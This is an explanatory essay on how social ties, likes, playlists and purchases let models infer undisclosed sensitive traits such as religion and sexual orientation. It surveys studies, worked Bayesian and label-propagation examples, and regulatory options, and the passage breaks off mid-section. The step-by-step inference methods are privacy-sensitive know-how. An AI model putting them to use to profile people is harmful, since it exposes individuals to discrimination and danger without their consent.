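# Can models be kept from inferring sensitive traits through social ties, likes and other indirect signals?

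## What is a relational proxy, and what might a rule against it forbid?

A sensitive trait is a characteristic that law or custom singles out for protection, such as race, religion, health, sexual orientation or political opinion. Many rules bar lenders, employers and insurers from using such traits in their decisions, and European data-protection law has its own list, called special category data. Even if an organization tries to comply by leaving a trait out of its data, other facts about a person can still carry information about it. Such a fact is called a proxy for the trait, and predicting an undisclosed trait from other data is called attribute inference. Statistical models can make these predictions even when nobody intended them to.

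A lender might stop asking applicants about their religion and delete the answers it already has, but keep records of their phone contacts, group memberships and purchases because these help predict who will repay. A model then turns these records into a credit score. If the records still determine religion, wholly or in part, the trait is in effect still in the file. Researchers call this redundant encoding.

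Real lending comes fairly close to this. In 2015 Facebook received a patent describing a lender that averages the credit ratings of an applicant's social connections and rejects the application if the average is too low (Fortune, 2015). Óskarsdóttir, Bravo and colleagues (2020), in *The Value of Big Data for Credit Scoring*, scored borrowers using mobile-phone data and the social networks in it. Purchase and payment data are much more common. Singhal and ElShazly (2026), in *Cracking the Credit Code*, a report for the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation, mapped 448 firms that score borrowers with unconventional data. About 82% of them mention transaction data, 20% phone metadata such as calling patterns, and only 1.6% social media. These figures come from the firms' public materials and may differ from what their models actually use.

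Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, distinguishes two uses of the word "proxy". "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" asserts a statistical association, while "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" describes what a model does with that association. In the sense used here, a proxy needs only the association. Many things therefore qualify, since almost any two interesting facts about people correlate at least weakly. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The allele's frequency differs by race, so the test result is a proxy for race, but it would be odd to accuse a doctor of racial discrimination for using it to predict sickle-cell anaemia.

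Facts can also combine into a strong proxy. The language a family speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are immigrants if the observer knows which country they live in. One sensitive trait can be a proxy for another. *Taipan* (2026), a paper on inference from network data, notes that disclosing one makes the others easier to infer. So the lender cannot clear its files of proxies by checking columns one at a time and deleting the suspicious ones.

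### Ties, links and co-occurrence

A relational proxy is a proxy made up of a person's links to other people, groups or items. The lender's phone contacts are the clearest example, because they record ties between people. Suppose an applicant, Anna, has a hundred contacts. Forty of them state their religion on public profiles, and thirty-five of those state the same one. Anna hasn't disclosed her own religion, but anyone with her contact list could look up those profiles and make a decent guess. The guess works because of homophily, the tendency of people who share a trait to be linked more often than they would be by chance.

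Group memberships and purchases link a person to a thing. Anna made these links herself when she joined a choir or paid for a magazine, but what they reveal about her depends on other people. If the choir draws mostly on one congregation, an observer learns this from the other singers, and Anna's membership becomes more or less revealing as they join, leave or talk about themselves.

Another kind of relational proxy is co-occurrence, where two people or things appear together in posts, places or shopping baskets. Westland, Phan and Tan (2018), in *Private Information, Credit Risk and Graph Structure in P2P Lending Networks*, used both phone communications and GPS locations to predict how profitable loans to particular borrowers would be. A call is a tie between two people, but a shared location need not be, since two phones that are in the same building every Friday at noon may belong to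 people who have never spoken. Similarly, a brand of candle with no religious meaning becomes a clue to a shopper's religion if people often buy it with products that do have religious meaning. Nobody declared these co-occurrence links, which exist only because somebody matched up the records.

A relational proxy differs from an ordinary proxy such as a postcode partly in degree, since a postcode is also informative only because of who else lives there. But Anna writes her postcode on the form, so she knows the lender has it and can guess roughly what it suggests about her. With ties, other people can supply the evidence without her. When a friend uploads an address book to a social network, Anna's number and email go with it, whether or not she has an account. Science News Explores' *Social networks can learn about you through your friends* describes how a network can build a "shadow profile",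 a set of predictions about a person, from what others have handed over. The idea came to public notice in 2013, when a Facebook bug exposed the email addresses and phone numbers of some 6 million users. With memberships and purchases, Anna knows about the link but usually doesn't know what the other members or buyers have revealed. With co-occurrence, she may not know that the link or the other person exists.

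Legal scholars use a broader term, privacy dependencies, for the ways in which one person's privacy depends on what other people disclose. Barocas and Levy (2020) survey them in *Privacy Dependencies*. In a tie-based dependency, an observer learns about someone through her relationships. Genetic testing is an extreme case, raised in a review of the article in the online law journal Jotwell. The testing company asks one customer for permission, and the police can then search that customer's profile to find distant relatives. In a similarity-based dependency, the observer reasons from people who resemble her and whose trait is already known, as in the choir and magazine examples. In a difference-based dependency, a person stands out against what others reveal. If Anna buys no food in daylight hours for a month each year, that gap is informative only because most customers' records don't have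 one.

### What a rule can forbid

"Do not use religion" sounds like one rule. It could be any of four:

1. Do not collect the trait.
2. Do not infer it.
3. Do not act on it.
4. Do not produce unequal results for people who have it and people who lack it.

The lender obeys the ban on collecting, and it can go on obeying it while breaking every other rule on the list.

The lender breaks the ban on inferring if its marketing department buys a ready-made model from a data broker, runs it over the contact lists and stores outputs such as "Catholic, 87% likely". No applicant disclosed a religion and the lender never asked, but it now holds a guess about each of them. This breaks the ban even if the credit model never uses the guess, because an employee could still look it up or a thief could steal it.

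A lender can break the ban on acting on a sensitive trait without storing a guess about it. Suppose a manager who dislikes a religious minority adds two percentage points to the interest rate of anyone who belongs to a certain community association. The files contain neither customers' religion nor a prediction of it, but the manager is still charging people more for their religion and picked the association for that purpose. Under US law, this is disparate treatment.

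In a version of this case without the manager, the lender trains its model only on past repayments, and the model gives lower scores to applicants whose contacts have defaulted. If one religious group is poorer than the rest, its members will have more contacts in default, and the lender may refuse them twice as often as other applicants without anyone having thought about religion. That breaks a ban on unequal results. In US law, it may count as disparate impact if the lender cannot justify the practice.

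A lender could also satisfy the ban on unequal results while breaking a ban on acting on the trait. If it knew everybody's religion, it could equalize approval rates by setting a separate cut-off score for each religious group.

A ban on collection can also target the proxy instead of the trait. Google's *Financial Services* policy for its Play app store bars personal-loan apps from reading a phone's contacts, photos or precise location. India's central bank prohibits digital lenders from accessing contacts and call logs, except for one-time identity checks, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq. Rules like these are clear and fairly easy to check, but they would deny the lender only contact lists, not purchase records. Most of the firms in Singhal and ElShazly's survey mention payment data.

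Tschantz divides proxy discrimination in a similar way. Capacity is how accurately the proxy can recreate the trait. Proxy use means that the proxy's value helps bring about the decision. Bottom-line impact means that the decisions end up associated with the trait. Use and impact match acting and unequal results quite well. Capacity matches inferring less closely, because a firm has the capacity once it holds a detailed enough file, whatever it does with the file. Banning the *ability* to infer religion would come close to banning record-keeping, so a workable ban on inferring has to target something the firm does.

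Use is easier to define. Tschantz discusses a test that changes the proxy in one person's file, holds everything else fixed and runs the model again. If removing choir membership from Anna's file changes her score, the model uses choir membership. That alone does not show anything wrong, since some models use nearly every field they get. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) therefore proposes restricting the use of protected traits and of *some* of their strong predictors, and leaves the question of which uses are inappropriate to a separate normative judgment.

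Inference is harder to define because it comes in two forms. The broker's label is an explicit inference, a field that someone can read, sell, correct or delete. An implicit inference is a pattern inside a score that nobody reads as the trait. Suppose the lender's model deducts 20 points for membership of the community association, 30 for contacts in default and 15 for shopping at a particular grocer. Each deduction is related to repayment. But if the three mostly occur together among members of one religion, those people start 65 points lower, and the score partly sorts applicants by religion in the process of sorting them by risk.

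*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) points out that a model can often still infer an excluded trait implicitly, through its correlations with the remaining data. One reason, according to the paper, is that if the outcome a model predicts is associated with the trait, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce that association. As the lender gets better at predicting default, its scores will more closely reflect any link between default and religion.

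Anna might well want a ban on inferring to cover implicit inference too, since a score that tracks her religion can lead the lender to refuse her a loan just as surely as a label can. But implicit inference leaves no entry in the lender's files for her to inspect or correct, and a ban broad enough to cover every such pattern would also prohibit many accurate scores, including ones that nobody objects to. A ban on labels alone is much easier to enforce, but it is also easy to get around, because a firm can get the same effect by using a score that tracks the trait without labeling it.

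### Measuring inference and outcomes

Researchers often measure how well a model infers a trait by its AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the trait above a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model estimates how likely five people are to belong to a religion. It gives the two members scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three non-members scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a member with a non-member. The member who scored 0.9 outranks all three non-members, and the member who scored 0.4 outranks two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is about 0.83.

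Lenders already use the same measure for their ordinary business, to see how well a score separates people who repay from people who default. Nothing stops an auditor from computing it a second time on the same credit scores, with religion in place of default. An AUC far from 0.5 in either direction would reveal an implicit inference. (A value of 0.1 is as telling as 0.9; the ranking is just upside down.)

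The chance that a given guess is right depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait, so a model with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants (5%) belong to a small religion, and a model flags 80% of the members and, by mistake, 10% of everyone else. That gives 40 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so a flagged person has only about a 30% chance of being a member. If half the applicants were members, the same model would produce 400 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, and a flag would be right 89% of the time. The AUC could be identical in both populations. Plain accuracy can also mislead. With a 5% base rate, a program that labels everybody "not a member" is right 95% of the time without inferring anything.

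For unequal results the simplest yardstick is demographic parity, the condition that a favourable decision is equally frequent in each group. Writing A = 1 for people with the trait and A = 0 for people without it, the condition is

P(approved | A = 1) = P(approved | A = 0).

If the lender approves 60 of 200 applicants from the minority religion and 480 of 800 others, the rates are 30% and 60%, and parity fails. It would hold if the lender approved 120 of the 200. Singhal and ElShazly recommend approval-rate parity as one of the checks for lenders to build into their models. It is a blunt check because it compares only approval rates, not which applicants in each group are approved. A lender that chose applicants at random would pass, allowing for chance variation. So would one that approved the most creditworthy applicants in one group and the least creditworthy in the other, at the same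 rate.

Checking for parity or for an implicit inference requires knowing who has the trait, at least for a sample of applicants. The lender that deleted religion from its files can't run either check until it collects that information again, infers it, or finds an outside party that has it.

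## How do friends and contacts reveal a trait that a person has not disclosed?

Guessing a trait from a person's contacts usually relies on homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with others like them. Homophily comes mainly from choice and opportunity. Members of a religion may seek each other out, and people make friends at school, at work and near home, places that already bring similar people together. A lender can use the pattern to guess an applicant's religion without knowing which of the two produced it.

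Homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves, is stronger for some traits than for others. In *Homophily in MySpace*, Thelwall (2009) compared 2,567 members of the social network MySpace with friends who had commented on their profiles. The pairs showed homophily for religion, ethnicity, age and sexual orientation, but none for gender.

### From a base rate to a guess

Suppose 10% of people belong to a small religion. Ben applies for a loan and doesn't mention his religion, but ten of his contacts state theirs on public profiles, and four of them are members. Before the lender looks at these contacts, its best estimate of the chance that Ben is a member is the base rate, 10%.

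To update it, the lender needs to know what share of members' contacts, and of non-members' contacts, are members. It can estimate both from people who have disclosed. Suppose a member's contact has a 0.30 probability of being a member, and a non-member's contact has a 0.078 probability. This is homophily, but not an extreme case, since 70% of members' contacts are non-members.

Each member among Ben's contacts is evidence that he is a member too, because such a contact is 0.30/0.078, or about 3.85, times as likely if he is. Each non-member is weaker evidence against, with a ratio of 0.70/0.922, or about 0.76. Multiplying the ratios for all ten contacts gives the likelihood ratio:

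(0.30/0.078)⁴ × (0.70/0.922)⁶ ≈ 42.

A set of contacts like Ben's is about 42 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. A base rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying these by 42 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of about 82%.

Six of Ben's ten contacts are not members, so a simple majority vote would classify him as a non-member. The calculation instead shows that he is probably a member, because four out of ten is far more than a non-member would usually have. The probability would drop to 48% with three members among the ten, 15% with two and 3.5% with one, so contacts can also reveal that someone probably does *not* have a trait.

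All this assumes that the contacts are independent pieces of evidence, meaning that once the lender knows whether Ben is a member, learning one contact's religion gives it no further information about another's. This is often false for real contacts because they know each other. Suppose the four members are a family that Ben rents a room from. Their shared religion is then closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Counting them once, with a single factor of 3.85, lowers the estimate from 82% to about 8%, which is below the base rate.

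Selective disclosure can also skew the estimate. If members of a religion face hostility and mostly keep their faith private, those who disclose it are an unrepresentative sample, and rates estimated from them may be wrong for everyone else.

Averages also mislead when a person is unusual among their own contacts. *Information Exposure From Relational Background Knowledge on Social Media* (Liu, Singh and Tian, 2020) gives the example of a doctor whose online community consists mostly of writers. Its method trains a model on the profiles in that community to distinguish the doctors from the writers, then applies the model to whatever the doctor has made public. The paper reports that this works even on people who rarely post.

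### When the contacts have not disclosed either

Ben's lender was lucky to find ten contacts with a stated religion, because often most of a person's contacts haven't disclosed the trait either. Label propagation deals with this by using estimates for some people to estimate the trait in others. Everyone who has disclosed the trait gets a fixed score, 1 for members and 0 for non-members. Everyone else gets a provisional score, which the program repeatedly replaces with the average of their contacts' scores until the scores stop changing.

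Take a chain of four people, in which Clara knows Dev, Dev knows Ella and Ella knows Finn. Clara is a member and Finn is not. Dev and Ella haven't said, so both start at 0.5. In the first round, Dev's score becomes the average of 1 and 0.5, which is 0.75, and Ella's becomes the average of 0.5 and 0, which is 0.25. In the next round, Dev drops to 0.625 and Ella rises to 0.375. The scores eventually settle at two thirds for Dev and one third for Ella. Ella's only contact with a known religion is a non-member, yet her score isn't zero, because Clara's disclosure reaches her through Dev. (These scores are useful for ranking people, but they aren't probabilities like Ben's 82%, since plain averaging ignores the base rate.)

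According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Mislove and colleagues (2010) looked for communities in the wider network, meaning clusters of people with many links to each other. They then inferred a person's hidden traits from that person's cluster.

A graph neural network spreads more than the trait. It starts with a representation of each person, a list of numbers that might cover age, income and shopping habits. Each layer of the network then combines the representations of a person's contacts, for example by averaging them, and mixes the result with the person's own:

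new z(v) = UPDATE( z(v), AGGREGATE( z(u) for every contact u of v ) ).

Here z(v) is the representation of person v, and training sets the weights that control the mixing. After one layer, Dev's representation contains information about Clara and Ella. After two layers, it also contains information about Finn, whom Dev has never met, because Ella's representation already included some from Finn's. A final step turns each representation into a prediction.

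Suppose one of the numbers records whether a person shops at a particular grocer. Dev has never been there, so his number is 0, but his contacts Clara and Ella both go, so their numbers are 1. If a layer gives equal weight to Dev and to the average of his contacts, his number becomes 0.5, and the model now describes him partly by his contacts' habit.

The network can pick up signs of Dev's religion even if the data doesn't record anyone's religion. If a lender trained it only to predict who will default, Dev's representation would still take in his contacts' habits. If those habits are common in one religion, his own religion may be recoverable from the representation. Whether anyone can then remove it is a separate problem.

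### How accurate are the guesses?

In an early test, two MIT students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, tried to infer sexual orientation from Facebook friendships. They analysed 4,080 profiles from the university's network, as Marcus (2009) reported in *‘Too much information’*. They fitted a model to the percentage of each user's friends who identified as gay men. On average, gay men had around seven times more gay friends than straight men did, according to the statistics blog FlowingData. The students then ran the model on ten men they knew were gay but who hadn't said so on Facebook, and it labelled all ten as gay. It did less well with women and bisexual people.

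The program identified all ten men correctly, but all ten were gay, so the check doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag straight men. That rate matters a lot when the trait is rare. According to the technology forum DaniWeb, 1,544 men had stated that they were straight, 21 that they were bisexual and 33 that they were gay. If a program caught all 33 gay men and wrongly flagged just 5% of the straight ones, it would make 77 mistakes, and only 30% of the men it flagged in these two groups would be gay.

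Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, compared several methods on the same people and found that counting friends can fail completely. One dataset covered 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr, from 55 countries, and another covered the Facebook profiles of 1,598 first-year students at a small college, 965 of whom had stated their political views. Zheleva and Getoor hid half of the profiles at random and predicted them from the rest. The Facebook data had no group memberships, so they treated students who listed the same favourite book, film or music as a group.

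| What the prediction used | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer overall | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Most common answer among friends | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Friends' answers, including inferred ones, repeatedly updated | 28.6% | 50.4% | 56.3% |
| Each friend as a separate clue | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Each group as a separate clue | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

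Guessing a person's trait from the most common answer among their friends was barely better than ignoring the friends. On Flickr, only 23.5% of links joined people from the same country, and the method mostly predicted "United States". Passing the guesses further through the network didn't help, because there was so little homophily (the tendency of linked people to share traits).

Groups did much better for country and gender. On Flickr, Zheleva and Getoor improved the result by keeping only groups whose known members came mostly from one country. This let them predict the country for about half of the hidden profiles, with 83.6% accuracy. One of these groups was called "::PONX::", the title of a Mexican magazine. They concluded that a member who claimed to be from all over the world was most likely from Mexico.

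None of the methods predicted political views well, and predictions based on groups were worse than the baseline. Zheleva and Getoor suggest that first-year students' taste in books and music may be only weakly related to their politics.

*Homophily and Latent Attribute Inference* (Al Zamal, Liu and Ruths, 2012) added information from Twitter users' friends to a model that used each person's own profile and posts. Accuracy rose clearly for age and political affiliation, which have moderate to high homophily, meaning that friends tend to share them. Gender showed no comparable gain. Predictions based only on the friends were better than predictions based only on the person.

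Gong and Liu (2018), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, used a much larger dataset than earlier studies, covering 1.1 million users of Google+, Google's social network at the time. They combined friendships with the apps, books and films that people had rated or liked on Google Play. Their method gives a fixed number of votes to the person whose trait is being inferred, then distributes them to other users through shared friends and items. The users who receive the most votes are the most similar to that person, and the method passes each user's votes on to that user's own city, employer or field of study.

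The method identified the correct city for 57% of users. When limited to the half of users with the highest-confidence predictions, it was right more than 90% of the time. Someone who wants to find only some members of a group can also skip the hard cases, so average accuracy can badly understate the exposure of people whose contacts are revealing.

Still, a person's city or employer is not usually a sensitive trait. Researchers often study them because many people state them publicly, which makes inferences easy to check. The systematic review *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* found only seven studies on inferring sexual orientation, two of which used network data.

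More recent attacks need less from the network they target. *Taipan* trains on a network in which several sensitive traits are visible, then infers those traits all at once in a different network whose owner has removed them. The attacker doesn't need to query the owner's model, so the owner has no suspicious queries to notice. The paper reports strong results even when the two networks differed considerably, and also when the target data came with formal privacy guarantees, but its tests covered only networks with homophily.

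### Why friends of friends can reveal more than friends

In Zheleva and Getoor's results, the most common gender among a student's friends was useless for predicting the student's own gender. Yet a model based on the same friendships was right 68.6% of the time when it used each friend as a separate clue.

Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, found an explanation in Facebook friendship data from 97 US colleges in 2005. Homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, was weak for gender. At Amherst College, where the data included almost equal numbers of men and women, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men. But the gender mix of people's friends varied more between individuals than chance could explain. Some people, whatever their own gender, had mostly female friends, and others mostly male friends.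 They call this monophily, for "love of one", and found it at all 97 colleges.

At a hypothetical college, women make up 70% of the friends of half the students and 30% of the friends of the other half, regardless of the students' own gender. Anna's friends are then as likely to be men as women, so counting how many are women doesn't reveal her gender. But if her friend Carl is one of the students with mostly female friends, a randomly chosen friend of his, such as Anna, has a 70% chance of being a woman. If she has three friends like him, and they are independent, the likelihood ratio is (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, which raises the probability that she is a woman from 50% to about 93%.

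The model in the table could also succeed this way. It could learn from students who had disclosed their gender that Carl's friends tend to be women, so it didn't need data on the gender of Anna's friends.

Altenburger and Ugander simulated networks that had monophily but no homophily. In these networks, methods based on friends had no predictive power, while methods based on friends of friends did well. In real college networks, a majority vote among friends of friends also considerably outperformed one among friends. The study covered only gender, so it doesn't establish how common monophily is for religion or health. It does mean that a company can't show that its network data is safe just by finding no homophily in it.

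### People who never joined

If information from friends can fill gaps in a person's profile, it can also be used to build the shadow profiles described earlier for people who have no account.

Testing this is difficult because researchers rarely have reliable information about non-users. Friendster, a social network that closed in 2015, was an exception because the Internet Archive had saved its public profiles and users' ID numbers showed the order in which they had joined. Researchers could therefore go back to an earlier stage of the network, treat everyone who joined later as a non-user, and check predictions about them against the profiles they eventually created.

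In *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014) used more than 3 million profiles to test whether people's friends reveal their sexual orientation. They sorted people into six categories that combined gender with the genders a person wanted to date. In one of their simulations, the model put 52% of the non-users with at least one friend on the network into the right category. This is a modest result, because always guessing "straight man" would have been right for 47% of the users with a stated orientation.

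The risk differed greatly between groups. Among people who had accounts but hid their sexual orientation, as more of the other users disclosed theirs, predictions improved twelve times as fast for gay men as for straight men. When the model guessed that a woman was lesbian, it was right up to 60% of the time, but it identified only 2% to 4% of lesbian women. Among non-users, the risk rose most for bisexual women as the network grew.

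*Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks* (Garcia, 2017) extended the Friendster work to relationship status. Predictions about non-users improved as the network grew and as more users shared their contact lists, and the two effects multiplied each other. *Collective aspects of privacy in the Twitter social network* (Garcia, Goel and colleagues, 2018) ran a similar test on a network that was still active. It predicted where people lived from friends who had joined Twitter earlier and had used its phone app, which was treated as a sign that they had shared a contact list. The median error was 69 km, compared with about 6,300 km for a guess based on random users, and the predicted city was correct 32% of the time.

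Horvát, Hanselmann and colleagues (2012) showed in *One Plus One Makes Three (for Social Networks)* that the email contacts of a platform's members can be enough to predict which non-members know each other. The platform could then use those predicted ties as further evidence about both people.

None of this shows that any company makes such predictions about non-users, as Garcia points out in Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

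In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) estimated how often an ideal predictor could guess the next word a Twitter user would write. They used about 31 million posts from 927 users and the 15 people each user mentioned most often. The past posts of eight or nine contacts were as informative as the user's own. Extrapolating to a full circle of contacts, they put the limit at about 61% using the contacts' posts alone and 64% with the user's own posts added. A platform could therefore keep about 95% of its potential accuracy after someone deleted their account.

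Most of the predictability behind that 95% comes from the English language and from events that everybody is posting about. When Bagrow and colleagues repeated the analysis with random users in place of the real contacts, the limit was still about 51%, so real contacts add roughly ten percentage points. The study also measured the predictability of words rather than traits, and a person's next word may be quite predictable when their religion is not, or the other way round.

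### What this does to consent

Refusing to disclose a trait may do little to keep it private if friends and contacts can reveal it, so consent may not give people the control over their information that it should. Gong and Liu point out that even if someone hides their list of friends, a tie remains visible when the friend's own list is public. Friends may also upload the phone number of someone who has never joined the network. "People giving contact lists, they're not doing anything wrong," Garcia told Science News.

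One contact's decision to disclose can greatly change the estimate for Ben. Suppose that, in the earlier example, only nine of his contacts had at first stated their religion, and three of them were members. The estimated probability that he was a member would have been 55%. When a tenth contact adds to her profile that she is a member, it rises to 82%. She had every right to disclose her own religion, and she may not have thought of Ben at all.

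Trying to fix this by asking for more people's consent quickly becomes absurd. If Ben's contact needed permission from everyone whose probability might change, she could hardly mention her religion in public. Garcia's lecture slides, *Complex Privacy in Online Social Networks*, argue instead for collective solutions, such as cooperatives that manage their members' data together. A cooperative could bargain over what a platform may do with contact lists, which no single user can do. But its effectiveness would depend on how many people joined, since non-members could still reveal things about members.

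The lender reached 82% without asking Ben anything, so a rule to protect him would have to restrict how the lender uses information that other people volunteered.

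## What do likes, playlists and purchases reveal?

A lender that can't see Ben's contact list may still see other relational proxies, such as what he likes, listens to and buys. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) is the best-known test of how much such choices reveal, and it used Facebook likes.

The data came from 58,466 volunteers in the United States who had used a Facebook app called myPersonality and shared their profiles and likes. A like could be for a band, a film, a brand or a statement such as "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps". The median was 68 likes per person, but the average was 170 because some people had very many.

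### From likes to a prediction

The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 otherwise. A model with a separate weight for every column would have too many weights to estimate reliably, especially for traits that only about a thousand people had reported. The researchers therefore first compressed the table using singular value decomposition, which replaces the columns with a much smaller number of components, each a weighted mix of pages.

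Here is a tiny version with five people and four pages, compressed to two components:

| | Baking | Gardening | Motor racing | Heavy metal | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Hugo | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Iris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Jonas | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Kira | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The decomposition sets the weights so that two components reproduce the original table as closely as possible. After rounding, component 1 is 0.8 × baking + 0.6 × gardening, and component 2 is 0.7 × motor racing + 0.7 × heavy metal. Gina liked both baking and gardening, so she scores 1.4 on component 1. Iris liked only baking, so she scores 0.8. Multiplying her score by each weight gives about 0.6 for baking and 0.5 for gardening, even though she never liked the gardening page. Gardening gets a value because people who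 like baking tend to like gardening as well.

In matrix notation, with M for the table of likes,

M ≈ U S Vᵀ,

where V holds the weights of the pages and U S holds the people's scores on the components.

This stage computes the components from everyone's likes, including those of people who have disclosed nothing else. It does not use anyone's religion or politics as an input.

The traits come in at the second step, logistic regression, which estimates the probability p that a person has a trait from their component scores C:

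log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀.

Suppose Gina and Hugo say they belong to a religion, and Jonas and Kira say they don't. The regression will give component 1 a positive weight and component 2 a negative one, and it will predict that Iris, who hasn't said, is probably a member. Kosinski and colleagues used 100 components for most traits and 30 for a few traits with less data, including sexual orientation. They always tested the model on people whose answers they hadn't used to train it.

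### Strong and weak results

| Groups the model had to tell apart | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American and white users | 0.95 |
| Men and women | 0.93 |
| Gay and straight men | 0.88 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 0.85 |
| Christians and Muslims | 0.82 |
| Lesbian and straight women | 0.75 |
| Smokers and non-smokers | 0.73 |
| People whose parents did or didn't stay together until they were 21 | 0.60 |

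Each comparison involved just two groups, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. The religion test, for example, left out everyone who was neither Christian nor Muslim.

Some of the predictive pages are unsurprising. Liking the "No H8 Campaign", which supports gay rights, was a good predictor that a man was gay. But fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay pages such as "No H8 Campaign" or "Being Gay". For the rest, the model had to rely on popular but weakly informative pages, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". Other pages are harder to explain, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

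Weak clues like these add up. Suppose a man has liked ten pages, each 1.3 times as popular among gay men as among straight men. If the likes are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1.3¹⁰, or about 14. In the study, 4.3% of the men were gay according to their profiles. From that base rate, the ten likes raise the probability to about 38%, although none of them would mean much to a friend looking through his profile. Removing one of the likes would therefore do little to protect him.

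### What an AUC of 0.88 means

According to the study's abstract, the model tells gay and straight men apart "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC, which measures how often the model ranks a randomly chosen gay man above a randomly chosen straight one. It is not the share of men the model classifies correctly, as many readers assume. Anyone using the model in real life would have a long list of people, most of whom don't have the trait, rather than one man of each kind to compare.

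To see what the model could do with a list, take 10,000 people, 5% of whom have some sensitive trait. Assume that the scores of people with the trait and people without it follow two bell curves of the same width. Then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.88 gives d ≈ 1.66.

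A threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the people without the trait has to be 1.64 standard deviations above their average score. That is almost exactly the average score of the people with the trait, so the threshold flags only about half of them. Among 500 people with the trait and 9,500 without it, 253 are flagged correctly and 475 wrongly, so only about 35% of the people flagged have the trait.

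A stricter threshold makes the flags more reliable but misses more people:

| Share of people without the trait who are flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 253 | 475 | 35% |
| 1% | 127 | 95 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 38 | about 10 | about 80% |

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, and real scores often behave differently at the extremes. Still, someone who wants a short list of likely targets can do much better than the 35% suggests.

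Such models make many mistakes, and Kosinski and colleagues warn that even incorrect predictions could threaten someone's freedom or life. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a man whom the police wrongly flag as gay is in danger too. He may never find out about the guess, and if he does, it's hard to see how he could disprove it.

A company may also have little reason to reduce the errors. If 35% of the people flagged have the trait, it is seven times as common among them as in the population. That makes the list very useful to an advertiser, and showing the wrong advert to the other 65% costs almost nothing.

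### Playlists

*All of Me* (Tricomi, Pajola and colleagues, 2024) used 10,286 public Spotify playlists from 739 volunteers in 76 countries, who answered a survey about themselves in 2022. Its models beat random guessing for 15 of 16 traits, but sometimes only slightly. For smoking, the best model scored 72.0 and random guessing scored 70.7.

*From Beats to Breaches* (Cecconello, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same playlists with more powerful methods. The best model on average was a graph neural network that links any two playlists with a song in common, so its description of one user's playlist also draws on the playlists of strangers who chose some of the same songs.

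The measure of success was the macro F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 combines the share of people given that answer who belong to that group with the share of the group's members who were given that answer. The macro score averages F1 over all the answers, so small groups count as much as large ones.

| Trait | Possible answers | Model | Published baseline | Guessing in proportion to group size |
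|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Age group | 4 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Country | 10 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| In a relationship | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Drinks alcohol | 2 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | 3 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Economic status | 3 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Does sport | 3 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The published baseline makes the model look better than it is. Cecconello and colleagues call this baseline a random classifier, but its scores match those of a program that gives everybody the same answer, which macro F1 heavily penalizes. Guessing at random in proportion to the size of each group would score much higher, as the last column shows. Compared with that kind of guessing, the model was better at predicting gender, age and neuroticism, slightly better at predicting drinking, and practically no better at predicting sport.

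Playlists leak information, but in this dataset they leaked much less than Facebook likes did. The survey had no questions about religion, politics or sexual orientation, so the results don't show how well playlists reveal those.

*Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers traits from the items a recommender system suggests to people. It reports 76% accuracy for gender on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings. But about 72% of the people in that collection are men, so always guessing "man" would be nearly as accurate.

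### Other people's comments

Ben chose his likes and playlists, but he has less control over what other people write under his photos. For *Divide-and-Learn*, Eidizadehakhcheloo, Alipour Pijani and colleagues collected 399,076 Facebook pictures from 9,280 profiles between October 2019 and April 2020. They tried to infer the owners' gender, age group and relationship status from the comments and from the short descriptions that Facebook generates for blind users.

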